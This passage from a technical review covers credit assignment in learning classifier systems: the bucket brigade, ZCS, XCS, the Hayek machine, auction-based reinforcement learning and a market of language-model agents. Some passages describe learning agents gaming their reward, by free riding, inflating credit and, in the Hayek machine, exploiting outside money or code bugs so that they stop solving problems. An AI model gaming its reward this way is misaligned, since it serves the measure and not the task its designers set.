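In 1985, Thomas Westerdale interpreted the bucket brigade in a way that makes R4's strength look less like a mistake. On this view, the algorithm rewards subgoals. A rule's condition describes a set of states worth reaching, because a successful rule can act there, and the rule that gets the system into that set earns credit. R4 did get the system to a state in which R6 could act. One could argue that the fault lies with R6's condition, and that making it more specific would also correct R4's strength. Grefenstette accepted the description but doubted its usefulness, since a subgoal may lead only to another subgoal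 that leads to reward in different circumstances. The doubt seems fair for a system that is still learning. It has to choose between R4 and R5 before it has found the better version of R6, and it can't tell from R4's high strength that anything needs fixing.

### Why long chains break

Grefenstette's proof of equal strengths applies at equilibrium, which long chains are slow to reach. If A, B and C start from zero, C reaches 90 per cent of its final strength after 22 passes and A after 52. The first rule in a chain of ten takes about 140 passes. During that time it may lose bids to other rules, or the genetic algorithm may delete it.

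Stewart Wilson and David Goldberg reviewed the field in 1989 and found that long chains were fragile as well as slow (quoted in Cliff and Ross, 1995, *Adding Temporary Memory to ZCS*). Early rules tended to be weaker than later ones, however often the sequence ran. Wilson and Goldberg suggested two causes. First, something can go wrong at each step, so an early rule is less likely to lead to the reward. If each link in a ten-rule chain holds nine times in ten and a failure brings no reward, the first rule's strength settles at 39 per cent of the last rule's. Second, many different sequences may lead into the same late rules, which therefore get more reinforcement.

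Cliff and Ross found the problem by accident while working with ZCS, a simplified classifier system that Wilson published in 1994. They built a test they expected to be fairly trivial, in which a simulated animal had to follow a single winding path of 18 cells to food. Every cell looked different, and only one move from each cell led closer to the food. ZCS could not learn the path reliably. When Cliff and Ross shortened it, ZCS did well with 6 cells and had occasional lapses at 9. With more than 11, its worst spells were worse than random wandering. In one run on a 13-cell path, it found a near-optimal set of rules, lost it, and then did worse than random for about 500 trials.

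They traced the collapses to two effects that reinforced each other. With random starting points, an animal that always moves correctly crosses the cell next to the food on every trial, but visits the far end of a 14-cell path on only one trial in fourteen. Discounting also made the reward reaching the nearest rules about 85 times as large as the reward reaching the farthest. The genetic algorithm therefore filled the population of 400 with rules for the last few cells before the food and deleted rules for the distant ones.

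Some of the new rules were overgeneral. The second and seventh cells from the food, for example, differ in only two of their eight neighboring cells but require opposite moves. Cliff and Ross trained a population on the last 4 cells alone and then put it on the full path. In 8 of the 14 cells not used in training, rules that had gained their strength near the food strongly favored the wrong move.

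Baum and Durdanovic go further than the 1989 review and write that classifier systems never succeeded in chaining rules together to solve interesting problems. Whether that is true depends on what counts as interesting, since Wilson's later experiments did produce good results on short mazes. The failures on long chains also suggest that Baum's diagnosis is incomplete. In Grefenstette's tests only one rule fired at each step, so rules could not free-ride on shared income, but the bucket brigade still did badly.

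### Remedies and what they cost

ZCS already included several changes meant to prevent free riding. It had no message list, and it gave credit only to the rules that had recommended the action taken. A rule could no longer gain credit by posting an irrelevant message at the right time, though duplicates of a useful rule still shared its credit. Without messages, however, the system had no memory and could respond only to what it currently sensed. Cliff and Ross restored some memory by adding a few bits that rules could set and read. One bit was enough to tell apart two places that looked identical but required opposite moves. But each added bit triples the number of possible actions. With eight bits, there are 59,049 combinations of movement and memory setting, far more than 400 rules can cover.

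Dividing payoff among similar rules lets free riders in, but it also protects diversity. If ten copies of the overgeneral rule that earned 1000 in one state and 0 in another share their payoff, each receives 100 in the good state and nothing in the bad one. Their average is 50, so the correct rule's 200 is now the better score. Bull and Kovacs describe a 1989 study by Smith and Valenzuela-Rendón that tested sharing on three simple logic problems. The genetic algorithm maintained a full set of rules on two of the problems with sharing and on none without it. It failed on the third because crossing two good rules always produced useless offspring. Preventing dissimilar rules from mating improved results on that problem, but the algorithm then no longer kept a full set on one of the others.

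A tax weakens rules that don't earn back the strength it removes. ZCS taxed every rule that matched the current state but recommended an action other than the one chosen. This makes the system commit to actions that have earned reward, but it also penalizes a good rule whenever the random selection picks a different action. Cliff and Ross point out that if an inferior action is chosen several times in a row and happens to succeed, the tax weakens the better alternative. A tax on active rules would not help with B and its four free riders either, because all five would lose the same amount.

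Another approach, which Lashon Booker introduced in 1982, is to breed rules only with others that match the same situation. Wilson proposed adding it to ZCS to stop rules near the reward from taking over the population, and it seems well suited to the imbalance that Cliff and Ross measured. Bull later showed that this kind of breeding alone can disrupt the sharing of reward in a similar system. Careful tuning may have helped ZCS as much as any single change. According to Bull, later researchers got optimal performance from ZCS on several standard tests but found it particularly sensitive to some of its settings.

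Others tried to shorten the distance credit has to travel. Wilson's *Hierarchical Credit Allocation in a Classifier System* (1987) proposed grouping actions into modules so that every chain stays short. In Grefenstette's illustration, entering a restaurant, getting a table and eating form one chain, while finding the door and opening it form another at a lower level. The system then has to discover good modules, which is also hard. Liepins et al. (1989), in *Alternatives for Classifier System Credit Assignment*, got better results on simple mazes by combining the bucket brigade with two other methods, merging rules into larger chunks and averaging credit backwards. Some researchers designed "bridge" rules by hand, which stay active from the start of a chain to its end and carry reward directly back to the beginning. A bridge receives reward because it is active when the reward arrives, exactly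 as a free rider does, so the bucket brigade cannot reward one without rewarding the other.

The largest gains in Grefenstette's experiments came from scoring whole rule sets, as the Pittsburgh style does. The task had 288 states and required eight decisions before each reward. The best possible score was 1000.

| System | What it scores | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | Nothing | 250 |
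| Bucket brigade | Single rules, by the strength of the next rule | 468 |
| Profit sharing | Single rules, by the final reward | 632 |
| LS-1.0 | Whole rule sets | 724 |
| LS-1.5 | Whole rule sets, with profit sharing to choose between matching rules | 791 |
| RUDI | As LS-1.5, with bucket-brigade strength to group related rules | 943 |

These are averages over five runs, and Grefenstette warned that the results for the single-rule systems depended on settings that nobody had much experience tuning. Whole-set scoring also took a lot of computation, since each run evaluated 2,500 rule sets on 20 tasks each, or 50,000 tasks in all. Profit sharing assumes that only one chain is active during an episode, so if many rules fired in parallel, it would give the full reward even to one that contributed nothing.

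Grefenstette's own system, RUDI, kept the bucket brigade but used it only to sort the rules in each set before breeding. Rules that often fire in sequence tend to have similar bucket-brigade strengths, so sorting by strength made rules that worked together more likely to pass to the offspring together. The performance of the whole set determined which sets bred, and profit sharing determined which rule acted. A rule that inflated its bucket-brigade strength would change its position in the list, and therefore which rules it was likely to be inherited with, but it would not win more bids or leave more copies of itself.

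## Classifier systems that reward accurate prediction

RUDI used different scores for different jobs, and Stewart Wilson's XCS does so within each rule. Wilson, who also wrote ZCS, introduced XCS in *Classifier Fitness Based on Accuracy* (1995). XCS scores rules one at a time, as Holland's systems did, but a rule reproduces based on how accurately it predicts its reward, rather than how much reward it receives.

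Wilson saw several problems with breeding rules by strength. Rules for high-payoff situations take over the population, and overgeneral rules can be as strong as reliable ones. Making rules share their payoff counters the takeover, but then a rule's strength no longer measures the value of its action. Strength gives the system no reason to prefer the most general rule among those that are always right. Breeding by strength also discards rules for poor actions, but a learner that compares actions needs an estimate for each.

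### Prediction, error and fitness

XCS replaces each rule's strength with three numbers. The prediction p is an estimate of the rule's payoff, the error ε is the typical gap between that estimate and the actual payoff, and the fitness F determines the rule's chance of being selected to breed.

At each step the system finds the rules that match the current state. For each action, it averages the predictions of the matching rules that recommend it, giving fitter rules more weight. Unless it is exploring, it takes the action with the highest average. The rules that recommended this action form the action set, and only they learn from the resulting payoff P:

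ε ← ε + β(|P − p| − ε)

p ← p + β(P − p)

The learning rate β is typically 0.2. In a one-step task, P is the reward. In a longer task, it is the reward plus γ times the highest average prediction in the next state, so XCS bootstraps much as Q-learning does. XCS updates every rule in the action set using the full value of P, and it does not lower one rule's prediction to raise another's.

The error then determines the rule's accuracy, κ. If the error is no more than a tolerance ε₀, the accuracy is 1. Otherwise it is

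κ = exp[(ln α)(ε − ε₀)/ε₀]

where α, a number between 0 and 1, is the accuracy of a rule whose error is twice the tolerance. XCS divides each rule's accuracy by the total for its action set to get a relative accuracy κ′, and moves fitness towards it:

F ← F + β(κ′ − F)

The relative accuracies in an action set add up to 1, so ten copies of a rule split one rule's share of fitness. This protects diversity as sharing payoff did, but does not divide the predictions.

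Rules also reproduce only within a niche, a group of rules that apply in the same situation. Wilson first used all the matching rules as the niche, and later only the action set. A rule for a state with low reward therefore doesn't have to compete to reproduce with rules for a state with high reward. *Accuracy Exponentiation in UCS and its Effect on Voting Margins* (Kovacs, Edakunni and Brown, 2011) explains that general rules still have an advantage, because they belong to more action sets and so get more chances to reproduce. Wilson expected rules to become as general as they could without losing accuracy.

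### A rule that earns 1000 half the time

Take the overgeneral rule from the bucket brigade, which earned 1000 in one state and 0 in another, equally often. Its prediction hovers around 500. Its average error is also 500, because the distances from any prediction to 0 and to 1000 add up to 1000. With ε₀ = 10 and α = 0.1, its accuracy is

κ = 0.1^((500 − 10)/10) = 10⁻⁴⁹

Suppose another rule recommends the same action, but only in the second state. It always receives a payoff of 0 and predicts 0, so its accuracy is 1. It gets nearly all the fitness in that state, so the system correctly values the action at about 0. The system now chooses the better action there, worth 200, which it usually didn't do under the bucket brigade.

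Inflated rewards don't help a rule reproduce either. If a flaw in the system adds 100 to every reward a rule receives, the rule's prediction rises by 100 and its error returns to its earlier level. An irregular bonus makes the rule's reward harder to predict and usually lowers its fitness. However, XCS protects reproduction from inflated rewards much better than it protects behaviour, because the inflated prediction can still affect which action the system takes.

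Fitness also affects which action XCS chooses, because XCS weights each rule's prediction by its fitness. Fitness is based on accuracy relative to the other rules in the action set, so if the overgeneral rule is alone in its set, its relative accuracy is 1, even though its accuracy is 10⁻⁴⁹. XCS will keep choosing the wrong action in the second state until it creates a more specific rule to compete with the overgeneral one.

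### Multiplexers and woods

Wilson first tested XCS on the multiplexer, a standard logic puzzle. In the six-bit version, the first two bits select one of the other four, whose value is the right answer. He varied the payments so that a right answer in one part of the problem earned 300 and a wrong answer in another part earned 700. Breeding rules by strength would tend to favour the wrong rule at 700 over the right one at 300. With a population of 400 rules, XCS learned to answer correctly and found the general rules behind the puzzle, each of which depends on only three of the six bits.

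His Woods2 test put a simulated animal on a grid with food and rocks. The animal sensed its eight neighbouring cells, each coded in three bits, and received a reward of 1000 for reaching food. There were two kinds of food and two kinds of rock, but the bit that distinguished the kinds didn't affect the best move, so good rules could ignore it. XCS came close to the best possible average of 1.7 steps. That is a very short chain, so the test showed little about how XCS would handle delayed reward.

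Later theory supported the multiplexer results. Bull describes work by Martin Butz showing that XCS can, with high probability, learn a certain class of logic problems in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The first rules must be general enough to cover the inputs, yet specific enough for some to be noticeably more accurate than others.

Kovacs's *Strength or Accuracy?* finds that accuracy has several significant advantages over strength. Most of the difference comes from strong overgeneral rules, which are a persistent problem in strength-based systems. The comparison is mainly an analysis of which rules each system favours, and well-tuned strength-based systems have sometimes done well in practice. *Recent Advances in Evolutionary Rule-Based Machine Learning (2024 to 2026)* (Schönberner, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent variant of ZCS, designed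 by Zang and colleagues, that learns from average reward. After they changed how it picked parents, it got the best or near-optimal results on two mazes, including Woods14, the 18-cell path on which the original ZCS had collapsed. Strength can evidently work on a long chain, at least with a different kind of reward estimate.

### The cost of knowing what not to do

XCS gives an accurate rule about a bad action the same fitness as an accurate rule about a good one, so it tends to build a complete map of the reward for every action in every state. The map records which actions are bad, which a system that kept only highly rewarded rules might never do. But it also requires more rules. In the six-bit multiplexer, 8 of the 16 rules in the ideal population always give the wrong answer.

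In a longer task the share can be larger. *XCS with Eligibility Traces* (Drugowitsch and Barry, 2005) uses an artificial world in which the shortest route to the reward takes seven steps and every wrong move leads to a one-step detour. Seven of the ideal population's 21 rules are enough to follow the shortest route, and the other 14 describe detours and the moves made on them.

UCS, a descendant of XCS for tasks where the right answers are available during training, avoids most of this problem. In the original version, a well-tested rule's fitness is the fraction of cases it classifies correctly, raised to a power ν. A rule that is always wrong has a fitness of 0, however predictable its failures are. UCS can do this because the labels provide an outside check, which XCS lacks when it receives only a reward for the action it took.

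Even with correct labels, the scoring needs to be strict. Kovacs and colleagues report that, on an 11-bit multiplexer, UCS never improved on its initial random accuracy on the training data when the exponent ν was 5, but reached 100 per cent when ν was 10 or more. A rule that is right 80 per cent of the time has a fitness of 0.33 when ν is 5, but only 0.11 when ν is 10.

### Overgeneral rules that pass as accurate

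XCS can detect an overgeneral rule only from differing payoffs, and its own behaviour affects which payoffs it receives. Suppose a rule earns 1000 in a common state and 0 in a rare one. With β at 0.2, a visit to the rare state raises the rule's error from 0 to 200. After 22 more payoffs of 1000, the error is back under 10 and the rule counts as fully accurate again. If the rare state comes up once in every 200 uses, the rule counts as fully accurate nearly nine-tenths of the time. It also matches more states than a more specific competing rule, so it reproduces more often.

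Stein, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *XCS Classifier System with Experience Replay*, attribute some severe failures to this sort of uneven sampling. They tested XCS on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. XCS failed to find a proper solution in 29 of 30 runs, while a deep Q-network, which estimates the values of actions with a neural network, failed in 3. When XCS started from widely scattered states instead, it had no failures on MountainCar or on a 16-state chain. This supports the explanation fairly well, since the change affected what XCS experienced but not how it did its scoring. But a designer can't always start a real machine in an arbitrary state.

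Experience replay stores past experiences and trains on random samples of them, in this case four per step from a memory of 50,000. On a version of the six-bit multiplexer with real-valued inputs, it raised the average reward from 926 to 958 out of 1000 and cut the prediction error by more than half. On the long tasks, however, it made the problem of overgeneral rules worse. The memory had the same gaps as the original experience, so replay only made the misleading error estimates settle sooner.

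Discounting hides overgeneral rules in another way. Suppose a rule recommends the right move in one state, worth v, and a wasted move in another, worth 0.71v because it adds a step. If the two states come up equally often, the rule's average error is 0.145v. One step from a reward of 1000, that error is 145, far above a tolerance of 10. Nine steps from the reward, v is only about 65, so the error falls to about 9.4 and XCS treats the rule as perfectly accurate.

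Wilson had noticed that errors far from the reward were very small, and by mid-1998 he had changed the accuracy function for that reason. Above the tolerance, it became

κ = α(ε/ε₀)^−ν

With ν at its usual value of 5, doubling an error now divides the accuracy by 32, whether the error is large or small. This helps XCS distinguish between two inaccurate rules, but it doesn't help with an error of 9.4, because every rule with an error below the tolerance still counts as fully accurate. In *Limits in Long Path Learning with XCS*, Alwyn Barry (2003) instead made the tolerance relative to each rule's payoff. If the tolerance were 1 per cent of the payoff, for example, it would be less than 1 at nine steps from the reward, and the rule in the example would no longer count as accurate. In Barry's first tests, the change let XCS learn longer tasks.

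A low tolerance also has a drawback, because noisy rewards cause errors that no rule can avoid. Kovacs showed how to design overgeneral rules that are fit in XCS by making rewards noisier in some states than in others. Suppose the right action in one state yields a reward of 1000 or 0 with equal probability. No rule can predict which reward will come, so even the ideal rule has an error of 500. An overgeneral rule that receives 500 in one state and 300 in another has an error of only 100 and a far higher accuracy. Relative scoring reduces the problem when two such rules recommend different actions, because they never share an action set.

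A similar problem arises when two places produce the same sensor readings but give different rewards. In 1999 Barry studied cases in which such places follow one another. A rule can't predict both rewards correctly, and making its condition more specific doesn't help because any condition that matches one place also matches the other.

### Wrong targets in long mazes

In a one-step task, XCS compares a rule's prediction with the reward from the environment. In a maze, it mostly compares the prediction with those of later rules, which may be wrong.

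Drugowitsch and Barry's seven-step world shows how this happens. The final reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.71. One overgeneral rule covers six moves, whose correct values range from 0.36 to 1. Suppose its prediction settles at 0.71. At the fifth state along the route, the rule recommends a detour worth 0.36, making it look better than the correct move, which is worth 0.50. If no better rule covers the detour, XCS trains rules leading into that state towards a target of 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.50, when the correct target is 0.71 × 0.50 = 0.36.

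If the overgeneral rule's prediction stays steady, an earlier rule can learn to predict 0.50 with almost no error. XCS will then rate the earlier rule as fully accurate, although its prediction is about 40 per cent too high. If that prediction keeps changing, so does the earlier rule's target, and even a sensible earlier rule will look inaccurate. A rule's accuracy in XCS therefore depends on agreement with other rules' estimates as well as on real performance.

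Drugowitsch and Barry tried to speed up learning in XCS with eligibility traces, a fading record of recently used rules that lets each new error correct all of them at once. In one early episode, an overgeneral rule's prediction was too high, and the correction spread back along the route. This lowered the predictions for the seven earlier moves, most of which were already too low, and made six of them less accurate. XCS with traces improved faster at first but ended up performing worse than the standard version.

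Both versions were then given the ideal rules from the start and could not create new ones. This time traces helped, as they usually do in reinforcement learning. The comparison is quite convincing evidence that overgeneral rules caused the damage, though it averaged only ten runs in one small artificial world.

Butz, Goldberg and Lanzi (2005), in *Gradient descent methods in learning classifier systems*, changed how much each rule learns from a payoff. They multiplied each correction to a prediction by the rule's share of the fitness in its action set:

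p ← p + β(P − p) × F/ΣF

A rule with 90 per cent of the fitness makes nearly the full correction to its prediction, so an accurate rule reaches the right prediction quickly. A rule with 1 per cent barely changes its prediction, so an inaccurate rule can't adjust to each new payoff, and its error stays high and its fitness low. The revised system reliably solved large, difficult mazes, whereas earlier successes had been limited to very small problems.

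XCS had also struggled on Woods14, but with the new updates it found optimal predictions there. According to Drugowitsch and Barry, this also required random starting points and a low error tolerance, both of which make overgeneral rules easier to expose. They doubted that the weighting alone would prevent such rules. They suggested, but didn't test, a "nursery" where a new general rule could learn without influencing the system's predictions until it had gone some time without overestimating a payoff.

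Other repairs act on the rules directly. Pier Luca Lanzi's "specify" operator replaces some of the # symbols in a suspect rule's condition with specific values, and a more recent procedure called absumption also targets rules that have become too general. Both require the system to detect a faulty rule first, which is difficult when the rule's error looks small.

### XCS in 2026

XCS remains the basis for much of the work on rule-based learning. A survey by Schönberner and colleagues covers 63 papers on the wider field from March 2024 to February 2026. Many of the newer systems classify data, where the outside check is immediate and people value rules they can read. Results on sequential tasks are much less consistent. In one study described in the survey, Steinberger and colleagues tested XCS on 51 problem instances from five reinforcement-learning benchmarks. XCS was competitive on the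 simpler problems and handled noise well, but failed completely on two of the benchmarks.

Some recent fixes come from deep reinforcement learning. Schönberner and Tomforde tried three on XCSF, a version of XCS whose rules calculate their predictions from the input. Using a slower-changing copy of the predictions to set the training targets improved performance slightly to moderately in most of the environments they targeted. A variant meant to reduce overestimation did the same, but double Q-learning made performance worse.

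The same two researchers also switched off the genetic algorithm. XCSF then performed poorly with simple linear predictions, but when small neural networks made the predictions, it did as well or better using fewer than 60 randomly generated rules on average, so breeding rules by accuracy was unnecessary in those tests.

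## The Hayek machine and credit as conserved money

XCS dealt with inflated credit by selecting rules for reproduction based on their accuracy instead of the payment they received. Another option was to keep payment as the measure of success but prevent components from getting money they hadn't earned. Miller and Drexler had proposed this in 1988 as an alternative to Eurisko's fixed evaluators.

In Eurisko, a judge could raise a heuristic's Worth without giving anything up. Miller and Drexler wanted heuristics to pay one another in a currency that none of them could create, and to pay the system for processing time. Suppose ten heuristics only praise and pay one another. Each starts with 100 units and spends 1 unit per cycle on processing. However they pass the money around, the group's total falls by 10 units a cycle and runs out after 100 cycles, even if nobody detects the circle.

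New money enters only from funders outside the system, who pay for finished results. The judges inside can keep evolving, because a judge that spends its money on bad work goes broke. This avoids the main drawback of Lenat's protected level, but the heuristics must still be unable to influence the funders. Miller and Drexler also conceded that a productive heuristic might inadvertently support a useless one, but they expected competition to eliminate this.

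### Selling the whole world

Conservation alone was not enough. Holland's bucket brigade already passed on whatever it collected in bids, and free riders still took a share of it. Baum (1996), in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, added clear ownership and named the result the Hayek machine, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. In the version that Baum and Durdanovic describe, each agent is a small computer program with some wealth, and the agents buy and sell the right to act:

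1. Every agent simulates its program on the current state of the world and calculates a value for the state it would reach.
2. It bids that value, or all its wealth if it has less.
3. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous owner and becomes the owner. The first buyer has no previous owner to pay, so its money leaves the economy.
4. The new owner carries out its actions and collects any reward.
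5. It sells the world at the next auction.

An agent with more than ten times the standard starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself at each auction. It provides the copy's starting capital and typically receives a tenth of the copy's profits. Agents also pay a small tax on the instructions they run. The system removes an agent whose wealth falls below its starting capital and returns the remaining money to the agent's creator.

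Baum and Durdanovic give the bids from one solution of Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to let a marked car out. The reward was 13.

| Buyer | Price paid | Money received afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1052 | 6.749 | 7.369 from agent 1011 | 0.620 |
| Agent 1011 | 7.369 | 9.208 from agent 1006 | 1.839 |
| Agent 1006 | 9.208 | 13.741 from agent 1198 | 4.533 |
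| Agent 1198 | 13.741 | 13.853 from itself | 0.112 |
| Agent 1198 | 13.853 | 13.000 as the reward | −0.853 |

Together the agents gained 6.251, which is the reward minus the 6.749 that the first buyer paid. Agent 1198 lost money because it slightly overestimated the reward, but it survived because it profited on other puzzles. The three earlier agents earned credit by leaving the cars in positions that others would pay more for, although none received any reward directly.

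### Why a newcomer should have to be useful

The design follows three rules. Everything of value belongs to some agent, agents trade only voluntarily, and whatever one agent pays, another receives. An owner can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself.

These rules remove the easy profits that free riders made under the bucket brigade. Suppose a useless agent tries to buy the world for 90, do nothing and resell it for 100. The owner can bid 95 to keep the world, then sell it directly to the agent that would pay 100. Competition pushes the useless agent's margin towards zero, and the tax turns it into a loss.

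In general, payments between agents cancel when the accounts are added up, so the agents' total gain equals the reward minus the first buyer's payment and the tax. If a newcomer makes a profit and nobody else ends up worse off than before, the total must have risen, and the extra money can only have come from the world.

However, voluntary trade protects the other agents only if they can tell a good trade from a bad one, and the first agents may not be able to, because they consist of random code. Suppose one of them bids 20 for a state worth 5. A newcomer can buy a state worth 12, turn it into the state worth 5, and sell it to that agent for 20. The newcomer gains 8 while the system loses 7. Credit inflation is therefore possible in the Hayek machine, but it stops when the overbidding agent runs out of money. That agent loses 15 on each purchase, so if it has 60 to lose, it can afford only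 four.

### Stacks of 200 blocks

The main test was Blocks World, in which the system had to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving blocks among three other stacks. It received a reward equal to the stack's height if it made a perfect copy and declared itself done, and nothing otherwise. With three colours there are about 10⁹⁵ possible stacks of 200 blocks.

Baum and Durdanovic's best run solved almost 90 per cent of the 200-block problems. Hundreds of agents acted in sequence on each problem, and the reward came only at the end. Most were "stackers", which tried different ways to add correct blocks. They bid roughly in proportion to the number of correct blocks they would leave. A few "cleaners" removed wrong blocks first, and "closers" declared the job done.

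In that run, the programmers helped the agents bid by supplying a function that counted the correct blocks. Without it, the system learned an approximate version and solved problems of about 50 blocks. With an extra instruction that made random choices, it discovered the exact function, but this ran so slowly that after a week it could reliably solve only 20-block problems.

Other methods did much worse. Temporal-difference learning with a neural network reached four blocks, or eight with the counting function, even though the programmers gave it a signal when the stack was complete. Genetic programming solved 70 per cent of three-block problems and 30 per cent of four-block ones. Hill-climbing, which keeps any small change that improves the score, managed about four blocks. The neural network was handicapped because its input covered only the top five blocks of each stack. The comparison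 with genetic programming is fairer because both systems produced programs in the same language.

On Rubik's cube, the system learned to place about 10 of the 20 movable pieces when rewarded for partial progress. It then stopped improving because the next useful sequence of moves was too long for mutation to find, and accurate credit only helps keep good programs that evolution has already found. On Rush Hour, the best run solved nine of the 40 commercial puzzles at once, while genetic programming solved none.

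Baum and Durdanovic also gave credit to agents that created other agents, much like the royalties Miller and Drexler had suggested. After a week, the system did 30 to 50 per cent better than a control that replaced each created agent with a random mutation. But the creators took so much computing time that the simpler system performed just as well.

### Breaking the rules on purpose and by accident

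The best evidence for the three rules comes from runs that broke them. When Baum and Durdanovic gave new agents money from outside, the system learned to exploit the supply and stopped cooperating to solve problems. Bugs in the code caused the same failure more than once. Baum and Durdanovic give no learning curves or counts for these failures, but the accidental ones are fairly persuasive because nobody designed the loopholes. Losing money was also harmful, and when the tax was too high, the economy collapsed into essentially random agents.

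In another test, the only change was that the system chose each winner with probability proportional to its bid, as ZCS did. The system never got past six-block problems, even with the counting function, and made no progress on Rubik's cube. Baum and Durdanovic blame the loss of property rights, since an owner could no longer refuse a low offer. But proportional choice also makes the system act badly. If the best agent bids 100 and 99 others bid 50 each, the best agent wins only 2 per cent of the time. The test doesn't separate the damage to credit from the damage to the choice of actions, and a chain of hundreds of sales would be sensitive to both.

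### Fraud, hold-outs and simple agents

Miller and Drexler accepted that a computer could rule out theft but not fraud, because no simple rule can recognise every false promise. They relied on buyers to be wary of fraud. A buyer in the Hayek machine can inspect the world for itself, but its formula for valuing the world may be wrong. Sellers then profit by leaving the world in states that the formula overvalues.

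The three rules make accurate bidding profitable, but many agents are too simple to bid accurately. In the first Hayek machine, agents were condition-action rules like Holland's, and the system solved large Blocks World problems only when it received extra rewards for partial progress. Agents with richer programs could calculate a different bid for each state, which removed the need for those rewards.

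Agents may also lack the information they need. In *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2001) gave the Hayek machine one bit of memory. On a toy task, the machine learned to use the bit to distinguish places that looked the same, and its solution was nearly optimal.

Under single ownership, an owner can keep the world by outbidding everyone else, so Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, suggest charging the owner a small rent. They also point out that only one agent can act at a time, and that it must value the entire world even if it changes only a small part.

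The proposed "wide market" divides the world into separate goods. An agent that turns two units of iron ore into one unit of steel, which sells for 10, could offer up to 5 for each unit of ore without having to value anything else. Prices would then pass backwards from final products to their inputs, much as errors do in backpropagation. The proposal is theoretical, and it assumes that each agent's actions affect only its own goods. If they also affected another agent's goods, the system would again have to divide credit for a shared result. Finding prices that balance all the trades can also take an impractical amount of computation.

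### Second-price auctions and clones

Baum had observed that an agent should bid the long-run reward from letting it act, but nobody had proved that agents pursuing their own profit would do so. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, tried to design an auction with that guarantee. They noted that making the winner pay its own bid gives it a reason to bid as little as it can while still winning.

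They used a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If the world is worth 10 to an agent and its rival bids 7, the agent pays 7 whether it bids 8 or 10. Bidding below 10 saves nothing and risks losing a profitable purchase. In their first formulation, the winner's gain is

U = r + γb′ − c

where r is the immediate reward, b′ is the highest bid at the next auction and c is the second-highest bid at the current one.

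This formula does not conserve money, because the seller receives the highest bid while the buyer pays the second-highest. For example, suppose two agents value the world at 1 and 2 but bid 100 and 0. The first agent wins, pays nothing and gains 1. To win, the second would have to bid over 100 and pay 100 for something worth 2, so neither has a reason to change its bid. The worse agent keeps acting, and the previous owner receives 100 that nobody has paid.

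Chang and colleagues' remedy was to include at least two agents, called clones, for each action. Clones value the world equally, so when they bid honestly, the two highest bids are the same and the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays. Chang and colleagues proved that honest bidding is then an equilibrium, meaning no agent can gain by changing its bid alone, and that it gives the best behaviour for the whole system. The proof doesn't show that agents will learn to bid this way.

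The test used a chain of six states, with a reward of 0.8 for reaching the far end within 20 steps. When sellers received the highest bid and buyers paid the second-highest, the agent for moving left outbid the agent for moving right, even with clones. Bids were partly random, so the top two were rarely identical. The system learned fastest with clones and a rule that buyers paid, and sellers received, the second-highest bid.

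The versions without clones failed even when they conserved money. Their agents bid close to zero, so almost no credit reached the start of the chain. Conservation prevented one kind of inflated price, but the system also needed competing agents to keep prices from being too low.

### Keeping corrections separate

The same group next asked whether a learning algorithm can correct one decision without disturbing the others (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021, *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*). Their example is a restaurant where one cook heats tortillas, another adds the meat and a third wraps the burritos. If the meat makes customers ill, the bad reviews should not change how the first cook heats tortillas.

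Their criterion is

I(δ₁, …, δ_T | x, f) = 0

up to a constant. Here δ₁ to δ_T are the corrections to the decisions at each step, x is the record of what happened and f is the set of current decision-making components. The equation means that once x and f are known, one correction gives no help in describing another more briefly.

Policy gradients fail this test because the action probabilities must add up to 1, which ties their corrections together. Methods that use several steps of reward fail because the corrections share a sum. Single-step temporal-difference methods pass as long as the sequence of decisions has no cycles. The components must also have separate parameters, as the agents in the cloned auction do.

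In a small experiment, the learner mastered the sequence of actions A, B, C and then faced a task in which only the last action had to change. The auction system adapted 13.9 times as efficiently as PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. PPO seemed to unlearn the first two actions and then relearn them. A version of PPO with a separate network for each action also adapted more slowly than the auction system, so separate networks did not explain the whole advantage. In another test, which returned the learner to an old task, the PPO version with separate networks did as well as the auction system.

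The criterion limits how far blame for one decision spreads to other decisions, but it doesn't protect the evaluator or ensure that corrections are accurate. The next agent's bid still determines how much the current agent earns, so an inflated bid produces a wrong correction even in a system that meets the criterion.

### Markets of language-model agents

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggested building these markets from language models, which could bid to add the next step to a shared chain of reasoning. Qi, Su and colleagues built a similar system in *Economy of Minds* (2026). All its agents use the same unchanging language model, but each has its own prompts for deciding when and how to act. The highest bidder pays the previous winner, and the last agent to act collects the reward. The system copies successful agents with variations in their prompts, and replaces failed agents with versions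 whose prompts it has revised.

Each agent's bid stays fixed. A new agent bids slightly more than its rivals at the first auction it can enter, so the system tries it at least once. Qi and colleagues also tried bids generated by the model and bids proportional to wealth, but fixed bids worked best. They relate this result to speculative bubbles in an earlier Hayek machine.

On a set of mathematics problems, agents limited to short outputs improved from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent in their best run. The mean in the paper's comparison of settings was 43.9, below the 51.9 scored by the same model working alone without the limits.

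In a test on financial research, the full system averaged 52.5 per cent, against 48.0 without the auction, 33.5 without copying successful agents and 26.0 without replacing failed ones. The auction therefore seems to have mattered less than rewriting the prompts, although agents' wealth also helped determine which prompts the system rewrote. None of the tests removed only the conservation of money.

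The economy does not fully conserve money, because new agents start with some wealth that the published training procedure does not take from their parents. This resembles the outside money that ruined cooperation in Baum and Durdanovic's runs. Regular rent removes some of this money. As another safeguard, if an agent goes broke during a task, the system deletes it, restores the survivors' earlier wealth and runs the task again, so a seller cannot keep money from a buyer that went broke in the same attempt.

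Qi and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the highest surviving bid comes close to the most any available agent could expect to earn by acting. The conditions include stable payoffs and a continuing chance that good new agents will enter. But these expected earnings include the next agent's bid, so the theorem alone does not guarantee that prices match real performance.

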